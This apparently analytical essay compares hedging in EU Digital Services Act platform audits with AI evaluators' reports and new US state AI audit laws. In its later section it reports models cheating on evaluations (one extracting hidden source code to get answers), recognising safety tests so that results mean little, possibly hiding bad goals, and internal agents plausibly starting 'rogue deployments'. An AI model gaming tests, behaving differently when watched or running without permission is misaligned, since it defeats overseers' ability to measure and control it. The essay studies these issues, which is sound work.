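The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an outside audit every year. The requirement applies to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as YouTube, TikTok and X. Auditors check whether each service follows the Act's rules, such as those on handling reports of illegal content, labelling advertisements and protecting children. The platforms published the first 19 audit reports in late 2024.

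Like AI evaluators, these auditors examine complicated algorithms for powerful clients and started without settled standards. The platforms choose and pay their auditors, as Zornetta (2026) notes in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, although the Act bans conflicts of interest and limits how long one firm can audit the same platform. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reports that three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits.

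### What auditors have to conclude

Many of the Act's duties are narrow. For example, a platform must confirm that it has received a report of illegal content, and an auditor can check this by sending one. The duties on "systemic risks" are much broader. Article 34 requires each platform to assess how its service could harm elections, public health or fundamental rights, among other things, and Article 35 requires it to reduce those risks.

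The European Commission requires auditors to reach a conclusion on each of a platform's duties with reasonable assurance, the higher of the two usual levels. The accounting firm Mazars (2023) had asked the Commission to accept limited assurance in the first year, while auditors and platforms worked out common criteria, but the final rules did not allow it.

An auditor can reach one of three conclusions on each duty. "Positive" means the platform complied, and "negative" means it did not. "Positive with comments" means it complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks about the platform's own benchmarks. The auditor also gives an overall opinion, which must be negative if any of these conclusions is negative.

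This rule makes the overall opinion almost useless for telling platforms apart. A platform with an independent 1% chance of failing each of 75 duties would have a 53% chance of receiving a negative overall opinion. In the second round of audits, 19 of 23 services received one. Google has an obvious interest in criticizing the rule, but the calculation above supports its complaint that its services received negative opinions despite complying with 94% of the audited duties (Google, 2025).

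If an auditor cannot reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance, the Commission's rules require it to explain the circumstances and the reasons, although "no conclusion" is not one of the three options. Some auditors never needed this clause. In Apple's *Independent Audit on the App Store* (2025), for example, the auditor reported that there was nothing it had been unable to audit. Other auditors used the clause for many of the most important duties.

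### Three kinds of hedging in the first reports

#### Silence during investigations

The European Commission enforces the Act against the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. It had opened investigations into several of them by the time of the first audits. Auditors gave disclaimers of opinion on the systemic-risk duties of four services under investigation: AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

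The auditors also left out rules outside systemic risk. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* lists 14 provisions that EY did not assess for Facebook, including rules on deceptive design and the protection of children. KPMG left out six for TikTok. EY said it could not obtain enough evidence to form an opinion because the Commission's investigation might produce "potentially significant contrary evidence" about whether Facebook complied.

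These disclaimers are hard to classify. They pass the simple test for a calibrated caveat, because they would be false in a report on a platform that nobody was investigating. But EY could have written them whatever it found when it examined Facebook. Readers learn only that the Commission is investigating Facebook, which the Commission had already announced.

#### No legal interpretation

The Act often uses words that need interpretation. For example, it requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook defines "frequently" as at least seven violations in a year, after which it blocks the user for 24 hours in the country concerned. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient.

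EY published the definition but did not assess whether it was strict enough. Its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, excluded "opinions of legal interpretation", and its report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. EY copied the text of the Act for its audit criteria and added Meta's definitions where there were any. Holznagel found no place in the Facebook report where EY called one of those definitions inadequate.

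This narrows the scope a great deal, since a platform can pass an audit against its own lax definition. The Act also requires platforms to offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling the user. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not save this choice, so users had to keep making it. EY did not mention the problem, perhaps because it had never decided how usable the option had to be.

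The Commission's rules partly encouraged this approach by requiring auditors to base their criteria on the platform's own benchmarks. But the rules also allow auditors to comment on those benchmarks without giving a negative conclusion, so EY could have written that seven violations seemed too many and still concluded that Facebook complied.

#### No assurance on algorithms

EY also audited YouTube. In its report, which Google (2024) published, EY warned that algorithms may not work as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases. It declined to give an opinion or "any form of assurance" on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms. Holznagel found similar statements in EY's other reports, as well as in KPMG's on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn. Because these statements fit so many different platforms, they are defensive caveats by the earlier test.

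EY inspected the code and documentation of YouTube's recommender systems, which choose what videos to show people, and checked that the main factors matched YouTube's public description. The caveat makes it hard to know how far to rely on that check. A reader might reasonably conclude that EY had verified the description, but EY says in the caveat not to rely on it for how the system operates.

The auditors may also have included the caveat to be honest about the limits of their methods. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) found inconsistent methods and little technical depth in how the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok dealt with recommendations, advertising to children and advertising based on sensitive data. The auditors mostly inspected documents, watched procedures and interviewed staff. These methods work well for financial accounts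 but can miss how an algorithm behaves.

Solarova and colleagues cite research that used accounts that had never commented on anything. For 34% of the videos shown to these accounts, TikTok said it was showing the video because the user had commented on similar ones. An auditor could have found this error by creating test accounts, but could have missed it by only comparing TikTok's documents with its on-screen explanations. Solarova and colleagues recommend simulating users in this way. The Commission's rules already allow such tests and let audit firms subcontract to people who can run them, so a lack of in-house expertise is a weak reason for not running them.

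### FTI's audit of X

By contrast, FTI Consulting, which audited X (formerly Twitter), reached conclusions on the platform's systemic-risk duties even though the Commission had opened an investigation into X in December 2023, partly over systemic risks. Two of those conclusions were negative. According to Albert, no other auditor in the first round gave a negative conclusion on systemic risk.

In X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)*, FTI found that X had not properly assessed the risks of each recommender system and did not measure whether its safeguards worked. FTI also wanted X to assess the risks of leaving some borderline posts online but showing them to fewer people, a policy X had treated only as a safeguard. Albert adds that X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but never gave it to the auditor.

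X told FTI that the tool for reporting illegal content was available only in the EU, but FTI's own testing found that it was available worldwide. Offering the tool worldwide did not break the law, but the finding shows that FTI checked at least some of what X told it.

FTI hedged too. It stated that its audit was "without prejudice" to any Commission proceedings. This acknowledged that the Commission might disagree, but did not prevent FTI from reaching a conclusion. FTI also left out duties for which it lacked evidence. For example, it could not determine whether X handled reports of illegal content promptly and objectively. That caveat is calibrated because it identifies a specific question that X's evidence did not answer. Less helpfully, FTI stated that X's claims of commercial or legal privilege had reduced the evidence "in some areas", which the summary does not name.

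#### A conclusion that the Commission later contradicted

FTI was willing to reach conclusions, but not all of them were right. The Act requires platforms to keep a public, searchable archive of advertisements. FTI concluded that X's archive contained the required information, although it found the search function impractical. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly over this archive. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) reports that the Commission had found that the archive lacked essential data and that X had put up barriers to access.

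The Commission had been investigating compliance with these duties since 2023, so it and FTI probably examined much of the same period. FTI therefore seems to have missed part of the problem. This supports the accounting firms' argument that the Commission may know things an auditor does not. It also shows why conclusions are useful. Because FTI reached a conclusion, people can compare it with the Commission's and learn something about the quality of FTI's work.

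FTI's negative conclusions on systemic risk are harder to check. The Commission had not decided that part of its case when it issued the fine.

### X changes its auditor

X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It cited the Commission's open investigation, uncertainty about what the law required and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round, it hired BDO, another large accounting firm.

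BDO's report, which X (2025) published, covers the ten months to June 2025. BDO divided the 75 duties it considered as follows:

| BDO's treatment | Duties |
|---|---|
| Positive, or positive with comments | 51 |
| Checked X's procedures on paper only, because no relevant case had arisen | 14 |
| No conclusion, because of the Commission's investigation | 10 |
| Negative | 0 |

The ten duties without a conclusion included both systemic-risk duties on which FTI had reached a negative conclusion, as well as the duties on the advertisement archive and deceptive design. BDO did no testing on any of the ten.

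The 14 duties that BDO checked only on paper include the duty to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content. X confirmed that no such case had occurred in the ten months. That would be surprising for a platform of its size, and FTI's report a year earlier had referred to suspensions. BDO may have had a good explanation, but it did not include one in its summary.

FTI had also found that X lacked sufficient controls to protect children. BDO's later conclusion on the same duty was positive or positive with comments. X may have improved between the audits, or BDO may have expected less of it. The firms' general conclusions are not enough to tell which, because the audits covered different years and used different professional standards.

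BDO still gave a negative overall opinion, even though the Commission's rules call for one only when the auditor has reached a negative conclusion on at least one duty, and BDO had reached none. BDO explained that the opinion would have been "positive with comments" without the ten gaps. EY dealt with similar gaps at Facebook and Instagram by giving no overall opinion in the second round. A reader who saw only the overall opinions would think BDO had been harsher on X than EY had been on Facebook.

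BDO also included a liability disclaimer much like the one British auditors adopted after the *Bannerman* case. BDO named the Commission as one of the report's intended users but accepted no responsibility "to anyone other than X". The contract between BDO and X is marked confidential in the published version, so the public cannot see whether it also limits BDO's liability to X.

X's change of auditor resembles Vale's replacement of the engineers who would not declare its dam stable, but a change of auditor can be innocent. AliExpress, the only other platform to change between the first two rounds, had no negative conclusion on its systemic-risk duties to avoid repeating, because its previous auditor, KPMG, had withheld conclusions on them. X had received a negative conclusion on those duties, and it chose a new auditor from an industry group whose policy was to withhold conclusions on them.

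### The second round

KPMG, one of the auditors, compared all 23 reports from the second round. Of the conclusions auditors reached, 79% were positive, 15% were positive with comments and 6% were negative. The first-round figures were 72%, 17% and 11%.

Platforms probably improved, since many had fixed problems that auditors had found a year earlier. But these percentages leave out the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. BDO reached no conclusion on systemic risk where FTI had reached negative ones, so the share of negative conclusions fell even though neither auditor had found that X complied.

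KPMG's figures for individual duties include the silences. The table shows the percentage of services that received each result.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | Unable to conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks | 32 | 45 | 5 | 18 |
| Consider how algorithms and other factors affect them | 41 | 36 | 5 | 18 |
| Reduce systemic risks | 30 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| Keep the documents behind the risk assessment | 87 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
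| Tell people what happened to their reports of illegal content | 19 | 19 | 43 | 19 |
| Handle those reports diligently | 38 | 29 | 14 | 19 |
| Avoid deceptive design | 50 | 30 | 5 | 15 |
| Protect children | 52 | 24 | 10 | 14 |

Each figure in the last column represents only three or four services, but these include some of the largest social networks, so the gaps affect far more people than one would expect from the percentages.

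Some conclusions were missing for reasons other than investigations. Zalando, an online fashion shop, had one of the highest shares of duties without a conclusion, along with Facebook and Instagram. Zalando's auditors said they lacked enough evidence. The explanation clause should work this way, provided the auditors identified what was missing.

### Why auditors withheld conclusions

Albert thinks the accounting firms were afraid of liability. An auditor who concluded that Facebook complied would look careless if the Commission then fined it, and might face a legal or professional challenge. This is Albert's inference, and the firms gave a different reason. Their industry group, the European Contact Group, which includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, had issued a position paper. By Albert's account, the group advised auditors that in many cases they should not reach conclusions on duties the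 Commission was already investigating, because the Commission might have important evidence they had not seen.

BDO explained this reason more fully in its report on X. The investigation suggested that X might be breaking the rules, but BDO did not have enough documents to know why the Commission suspected this or what criteria it was applying. BDO said it therefore could not identify all the relevant risks or design suitable tests. It followed ISAE 3000, which does not allow an unqualified conclusion without enough evidence. FTI followed different standards, written for information systems audits, which may partly explain why it acted differently.

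#### Whether the law allows it

Holznagel argues that the Act does not let auditors skip a duty because it is under investigation. He rejects several possible defences. Auditors must examine evidence even if it is confidential, though the platform can remove it from the published report. A platform's refusal to cooperate might excuse the auditor, but EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. Companies have only a limited right not to incriminate themselves, and the auditors had not relied on it.

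The accounting firms can cite the explanation clause, which covers any case where an auditor lacks reasonable assurance. The clause doesn't list acceptable reasons, so the dispute is about whether an open investigation leaves an auditor without enough evidence. Holznagel has the better argument. The Commission's rules require an auditor with reasonable doubts about a platform to adapt its methods and run more tests. An open investigation is a good reason for doubt, but these auditors responded to it by testing less.

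The possibility of unseen evidence against a platform is also a reason to withhold positive conclusions, but not negative ones. Such evidence would not make a platform compliant if it had failed to produce a required risk assessment. BDO's point about unknown criteria is stronger, because the Commission might interpret the law more leniently than an auditor would. Even then, BDO could have run tests and reported the results without a conclusion, as accountants do in an agreed-upon procedures engagement.

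#### Fear of contradiction

A small addition to the threshold model shows how an investigation could make an auditor prefer to give no conclusion. Suppose an auditor loses 10 if someone exposes a wrong conclusion, whether positive or negative, and loses 1 if it gives no conclusion. If the Commission is certain to expose any mistake, the auditor should give a conclusion only when it is at least 90% sure. If the chance of exposure is only 5%, the auditor loses an average of 0.5 when it is wrong, which is less than the 1 it loses by giving no conclusion, so it should always give one.

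The loss of 10 could come from a lawsuit, a professional penalty or embarrassment. The model's result is the same in each case, so the auditors' silence alone cannot show that liability caused it. Missing evidence would have a similar effect, by making the auditor less sure of its conclusion. An investigation plausibly changes both the loss and how sure the auditor is.

These platform audits have always carried the same legal risks, so they also lack the earlier period for comparison that was available for American auditors. BDO's disclaimer of liability is routine wording for a British auditor, so it is weak evidence of why BDO withheld these ten conclusions. FTI faced the same Act and the same kind of investigation and still reached conclusions. Liability may have contributed to the accounting firms' decisions to withhold conclusions, but it did not prevent auditors from reaching them.

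#### Client pressure

A platform under investigation has a reason to prefer that its auditor say nothing. The Commission makes its own legal findings, but a negative audit can add to the facts it considers. The platform also chooses its auditor, and after X's switch to BDO, other audit firms have reason to expect that a critical report could lose them a client.

But auditors did criticise their clients on other matters. In the second round, they gave 43% of services a negative conclusion on whether the service told people who reported illegal content what had happened to their reports. General pressure to please clients cannot easily explain why auditors were so critical there but silent on systemic risk. Pressure might have been greater where the Commission was already investigating, since conclusions on those matters could do a platform more harm. EY's statement that Facebook imposed no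 limits on its work is some evidence against direct interference, though a platform that expected its auditor to stay silent would have had no need to interfere.

#### Vague duties

Auditors had complained about undefined criteria before the first audit. In 2023, Mazars argued that auditors should not be responsible for defining the criteria and asked the Commission or an independent body to do it. It proposed using the platforms' own criteria until then. Mazars presented its request as a way to make audits consistent and comparable, and did not mention lawsuits.

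Vagueness seems to have affected the reports. Auditors gave 87% of services a plainly positive conclusion on keeping documents, which is easy to check, but only 32% received one on assessing systemic risks properly, which is a matter of judgment. The most common conclusion on risk assessment was "positive with comments", and Albert found that the comments in the first round were mostly vague requests for clearer policies or better documentation. When auditors thought platforms needed to decide more carefully which new features required a risk assessment, they recommended policies and training but did not identify a feature that should have been assessed.

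But vagueness cannot explain the disclaimers of opinion. In the first round, EY reached conclusions on YouTube's systemic-risk duties but withheld them on Facebook's, although the law was equally vague for both. EY gave the Commission's investigation as the reason. Vague duties therefore seem to have led auditors to make mild comments, while investigations led them to withhold conclusions.

### How long the silence could last

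The Commission opened its investigation of X in December 2023 and took two years to issue a fine, which covered only some of the duties under investigation. By the end of 2025, it had opened 15 investigations under the Act and completed three. An auditor that says nothing about the duties under investigation until a case ends could therefore leave them out of two or three yearly audits. Albert warns that the gap could last longer if auditors also wait for appeals.

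By December 2025, the Commission had not formally responded to the practice, though it had seen the reports. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes how the Commission and national regulators spent a year studying the first audits and risk assessments. Because the Commission did not object, auditors risked little by staying silent. It could also have reduced their uncertainty by sharing its criteria with them, though it might not want to reveal its case to a firm that works for the platform.

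The third round of audits, for 2025–26, can help distinguish between the explanations. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting children, which state, for example, that asking users their age is not enough. In *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026) expect that platforms and auditors can use these guidelines as benchmarks, although they are not binding. If vague duties were the main problem, auditors should reach firmer conclusions on the protection of children, even at platforms under investigation. If conclusions become firmer only at platforms that are not under investigation, clearer criteria will not have been enough.

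The fine against X provides a second test of why auditors withhold conclusions. The Commission has now explained what it found wrong with X's advertisement archive, so an auditor can no longer say that it doesn't know the Commission's reasons. If X's auditor still withheld a conclusion on the archive, fear of being contradicted by the Commission or by a court on appeal would be a much more convincing explanation than missing evidence.

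## AI evaluators' reports and the new AI audit laws

Nobody appears to have sued an AI evaluator over a danger it missed, so evaluators' current reports show how much they hedge under little pressure from liability. These reports will be a useful baseline after January 2028, when Illinois begins to require yearly audits of the largest AI developers.

### Five assessments by METR

Some of the most detailed public reports come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' claims about their risks. METR takes no payment for this work, although developers let it access and use their models for free, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The table covers five of METR's assessments.

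| Subject | Access and time | Conclusion | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | Confidential information from OpenAI | A low-risk, incremental improvement | The measured ability could lie anywhere in a fairly wide range |
| Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage (March 2026) | Unredacted risk report and answers to over two dozen questions; three weeks | Risk "very low but not negligible" | The model may have recognised safety tests |
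| AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (February to March 2026) | The companies' best internal models, with their raw reasoning; a one-month window | Agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" but not make them highly robust | Companies could withdraw silently |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | The final model, a "railfree" version and raw reasoning | Could not fully automate AI research | Cheating made the main measurement unreliable |
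| The pace of AI progress at Anthropic (November 2026) | Staff interviews and internal data; eleven weeks | Models improving about twice as fast as before | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

#### A model that cheated

METR often measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol was hard to measure because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore published three estimates.

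| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

The interval in the middle row runs from under two working days to more than five working years. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, because other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that it was not far ahead of its rivals.

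These caveats are calibrated. The numbers would be false for another model, and readers can see from them how much the answer depends on how cheating is treated. Readers who distrust OpenAI's own test scores also know to discount the conclusion.

In another caveat in the same report, one closer to a disclaimer, METR warns that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability" that the public can rely on. A lawyer might have suggested this, since it would help METR argue that it had accepted no responsibility to third parties. But METR's stated reason is that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

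METR put almost the same note about OpenAI's approval at the top of its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the note looks like boilerplate if the test is whether a sentence could be moved to another report. Standard wording can still be informative if it distinguishes one kind of report from another. This note would be false in METR's reports on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without any company's involvement.

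#### Reviewing a developer's argument

In February 2026, Anthropic gave METR a draft of its argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to commit sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR agreed with the conclusion in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) but criticised some of the evidence.

For example, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR points out that five of them had first answered that this was likely or already possible, then changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thinks the follow-up may have pressured them. METR also counted 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tests, compared with five for the previous model, but added that it had not checked both models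 the same way.

METR admits it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This caveat is especially useful to anyone deciding whether to release a model, because that evidence doesn't exist before release.

The review also seems to have improved Anthropic's case. After Anthropic revised its report, METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its own experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained errors.

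Anthropic did not use its power to veto the whole review, and METR reworded only one minor point to protect confidential information. But a reader who sees only the reviews that developers allowed can't tell whether harsher ones were vetoed.

#### Hedging in the developers' favour

The same problem could affect METR's study of whether four companies' internal AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. A company could leave the study without public notice until it approved the use of its confidential information. If companies left whenever the findings looked bad, the published study would make the industry look safer than it was.

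METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses other compromises. METR needs good relationships with developers, so it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions and says the companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on earlier arrangements.

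Leaving out a weak claim is often good practice, but METR does not describe a similar rule for flattering claims. A developer that felt unfairly criticised could refuse METR access next time, so METR has a reason to avoid false alarms even though no client pays it. Moderate liability might correct this kind of bias.

The bias has not stopped METR from publishing unwelcome findings. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of another Anthropic risk report, saying it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. In its November review of the next version, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

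#### Conclusions without the evidence

METR based that review on its longest assessment of the five. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews.

METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of AI tests had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but that a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it reflects uncertainty from the choice of method as well as from chance.

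Readers can't check most of the other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table is about as calibrated as a caveat on missing evidence can be, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment. Many seem to have trusted it, since Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) states that the assessment led many people to expect faster progress.

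### When the model recognises the test

Apollo Research, a safety lab that tests models for deception, could not reach a conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6. It got no meaningful results because the model recognised too often that it was being tested. This account comes from *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical essay on the website LessWrong.

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better during tests, so good test results are weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use even when it did not mention this in its reasoning. An evaluator therefore can't solve the problem by discarding the tests in which the model says it is being tested.

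In the threshold model, an AI model that hides its behaviour in tests reduces the tests' discrimination, d. If d falls to zero, repeating the same tests adds no information, and an honest evaluator should disclaim an opinion. An evaluator afraid of liability would also disclaim, but the reason here was specific to the AI model, and Anthropic's findings support it.

METR reached an overall conclusion about the same model at around the same time, but it examined a broader argument, which also covered the limits of the model's abilities, Anthropic's monitoring and the weeks of public use. It still marked itself "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. Both evaluators faced little liability, so their methods and the questions they asked explain the difference better than fear of a lawsuit. Withholding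 a conclusion on one claim while judging the others is more useful to readers than saying nothing about the model.

The LessWrong essay complains that Anthropic treated Apollo's lack of results as a minor procedural detail. If a developer can release a model just as easily after an evaluator disclaims an opinion as after a favourable report, the disclaimer may protect the evaluator but protects nobody else.

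### More caution without more liability

METR's reports became more cautious between late 2025 and late 2026. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a time horizon of 162 minutes and a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so the top of the range was about five times the bottom. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the top was eight times the bottom by METR's usual method and almost 900 times the bottom when METR excluded the cheating. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

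The models cheated more and became better at recognising tests over that year, while evaluators' liability does not seem to have changed much. So if auditors' reports in 2028 contain more caveats than METR's reports of 2025, the new laws will not necessarily be the cause. The evidence that they were would be stronger if the extra caveats were general and did not vary between models, or if they appeared mainly in reports by evaluators whom victims could sue.

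Contract law already affects these reports. METR signed confidentiality agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and a breach could lead to a lawsuit or the loss of access. Most of the omissions in its reports come from these agreements. If an evaluator also owed a legal duty to the public, it would have legal reasons both to reveal a danger and to withhold the evidence for it.

### Why these tests invite hedging

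Testing for dangerous capabilities leaves an evaluator with several true but vague things to say.

An evaluator's failure to find an ability does not prove that the model lacks it. Suppose an evaluator asks a model for help with an attack 300 times and never gets anything useful. If the attempts are independent, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%, because a model with a 1% success rate would fail 300 times in a row only about 5% of the time. This statement is calibrated, but it covers only attempts like the evaluator's. An attacker might find a better way to ask, or train a stolen copy of the model to be more helpful.

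METR raised this problem in its review of Opus 4.6, objecting that Anthropic's evidence about the model's ability to conceal its reasoning did not rely on strong methods such as further training. An evaluator that names the methods it did not try helps readers judge how likely a hidden ability is. It could instead give a general warning that something may be hidden, which would be just as true and take less work.

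Models also change quickly. METR published evaluations of GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November and GPT-5.6 Sol the following June, so a yearly audit could easily describe a model that the developer has already replaced. METR thought Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 might differ enough that the earlier model's good behaviour provided no strong assurance about the later one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw it automatically when one of them no longer holds. For example, an auditor could write that a conclusion lapses if the developer trains the model further, which is more useful to readers than a general warning that models may change because it names an event they can watch for.

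Finally, the harms are rare and could be enormous, which makes evaluators' accuracy very hard to check. Suppose an evaluator clears 20 models and estimates that each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the estimate is right, there is a 98% chance that none will. If the true risk is ten times higher, there is still an 82% chance that none will, so a careless evaluator can look as reliable as a careful one for years. Auditors' warnings of business failure are much easier to check, because dozens of companies fail even in a fairly small market.

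The damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything an evaluator owned. More careful testing would reduce a small chance of bankruptcy by an amount nobody could measure, whereas a vague caveat takes almost no effort to add. Evaluators are therefore more tempted to hedge than auditors, who get more feedback on their judgment and usually face smaller losses.

### What the new laws ask auditors to report

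Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires outside audits. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California's law is voluntary for developers, and New York's is only a proposal.

| | Illinois Act | California's SB 813 | New York's S. 10373 |
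|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Signed in September 2026 | Introduced in May 2026 |
| Must large developers hire an auditor? | Yes, every year | No | Yes, every year |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the Act, and internal controls | Controls needed to comply with state law | Compliance with the developer's own safety framework |
| Where the standards come from | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" | Criteria from a state agency, due by January 2028 | Rules from a state office, due by July 2028 |

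#### Illinois

The Illinois Act requires a developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability and how the developer will respond.

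The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the Act and had adequate internal controls for compliance, but does not have to certify that a model is safe. Suppose a developer's framework promises that biologists will ask each new model 50 questions before its release. The biologists ask all 50 and find nothing dangerous, but the model can help with an attack that none of the questions covered. The auditor could still correctly report that the developer had complied.

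This narrower question makes the audit easier to do well but less informative about danger. It has the same weakness as the audit of Facebook, in which the auditor accepted the company's own definition of a "frequent" offender.

The auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied". If the developer did not, the auditor must explain each deviation and recommend improvements. A single late incident report need not change the overall conclusion, unlike in the European platform audits, where one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. But the auditor has a lot of freedom to decide what is substantial. It might treat serious failings as minor to avoid upsetting its client, or declare non-compliance over a missed deadline to protect itself from lawsuits.

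The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and send the report to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. It must also keep the report for the life of the model plus five years. These rules would make it easier to compare the auditor's conclusion with later events and would preserve evidence for a lawsuit.

#### California and New York

California's SB 813 lets the state designate expert AI auditors as "independent verification organizations", according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). By January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must decide what these auditors need to show and when it will suspend or remove them. Grounds for suspension or removal could include ignoring standards, making misleading statements in audit reports, poor record-keeping or conduct that casts doubt on their competence.

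Unlike a court awarding damages, the agency doesn't need to wait for a disaster to penalize an auditor. It could revoke the auditor's designation for careless work on a model that turned out to be harmless, which gives the auditor a reason to do the work properly even when the chance of a catastrophe is tiny. But if the agency mostly examines records, the auditor may produce thorough records instead of better tests, like the evaluator in the earlier example that added only paperwork.

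The auditor must also report its methods to the state every year. It may redact this report to protect matters such as trade secrets or public safety, but it generally has to describe what it redacted and why.

Under New York's proposal, the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a verifier would answer more useful questions. It would examine whether the developer had followed its safety framework, where the framework was too vague to judge, whether the developer's redactions were legal, and whether its statements about catastrophic risk conflicted with the verifier's findings. The developer would have to provide unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary for the assessment.

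The verifier would publish its own summary, whereas in Illinois the developer publishes the redacted report. That would make it harder for a developer to misrepresent a critical report. However, the bill would exempt the full report from the state's public records law, so outsiders might struggle to tell whether the verifier had hedged in the summary or in the original. From 2029, developers could hire only state-accredited verifiers, and the state could revoke accreditation.

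### Who could still sue an auditor

The financial penalties in these measures fall on developers. In Illinois, a developer that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. New York's bill would set the same maximums.

Accounts of the Illinois legislation differ on how far it limits lawsuits. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, reported in its coverage of the Senate vote that amendments had "clarified that no civil liability is created". LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), which summarises the version both houses passed, states more narrowly that the Act creates no private right of action, so an injured person can't sue someone just for breaking it.

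Under either wording, the Act does not create a new kind of claim. People can still make the claims they could already make under ordinary negligence law, unless another provision blocks them.

SB 813 is similarly limited. It does not make anyone liable "solely for failure to comply with a standard", but someone who sues an auditor for negligence could still try to use the failure as evidence of carelessness. The law also provides that a proper audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from the defendant's development, modification or use of AI. This mainly concerns developers, because auditors do not normally develop, modify or use the models they examine in this sense. A developer could therefore use a favourable audit in its defence, but an auditor sued by a victim would have to rely on ordinary law.

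That rule also affects which audits developers want. A critical report could help victims, and audits under SB 813 are voluntary, so a developer with doubts about a model might ask for a narrow audit or none at all.

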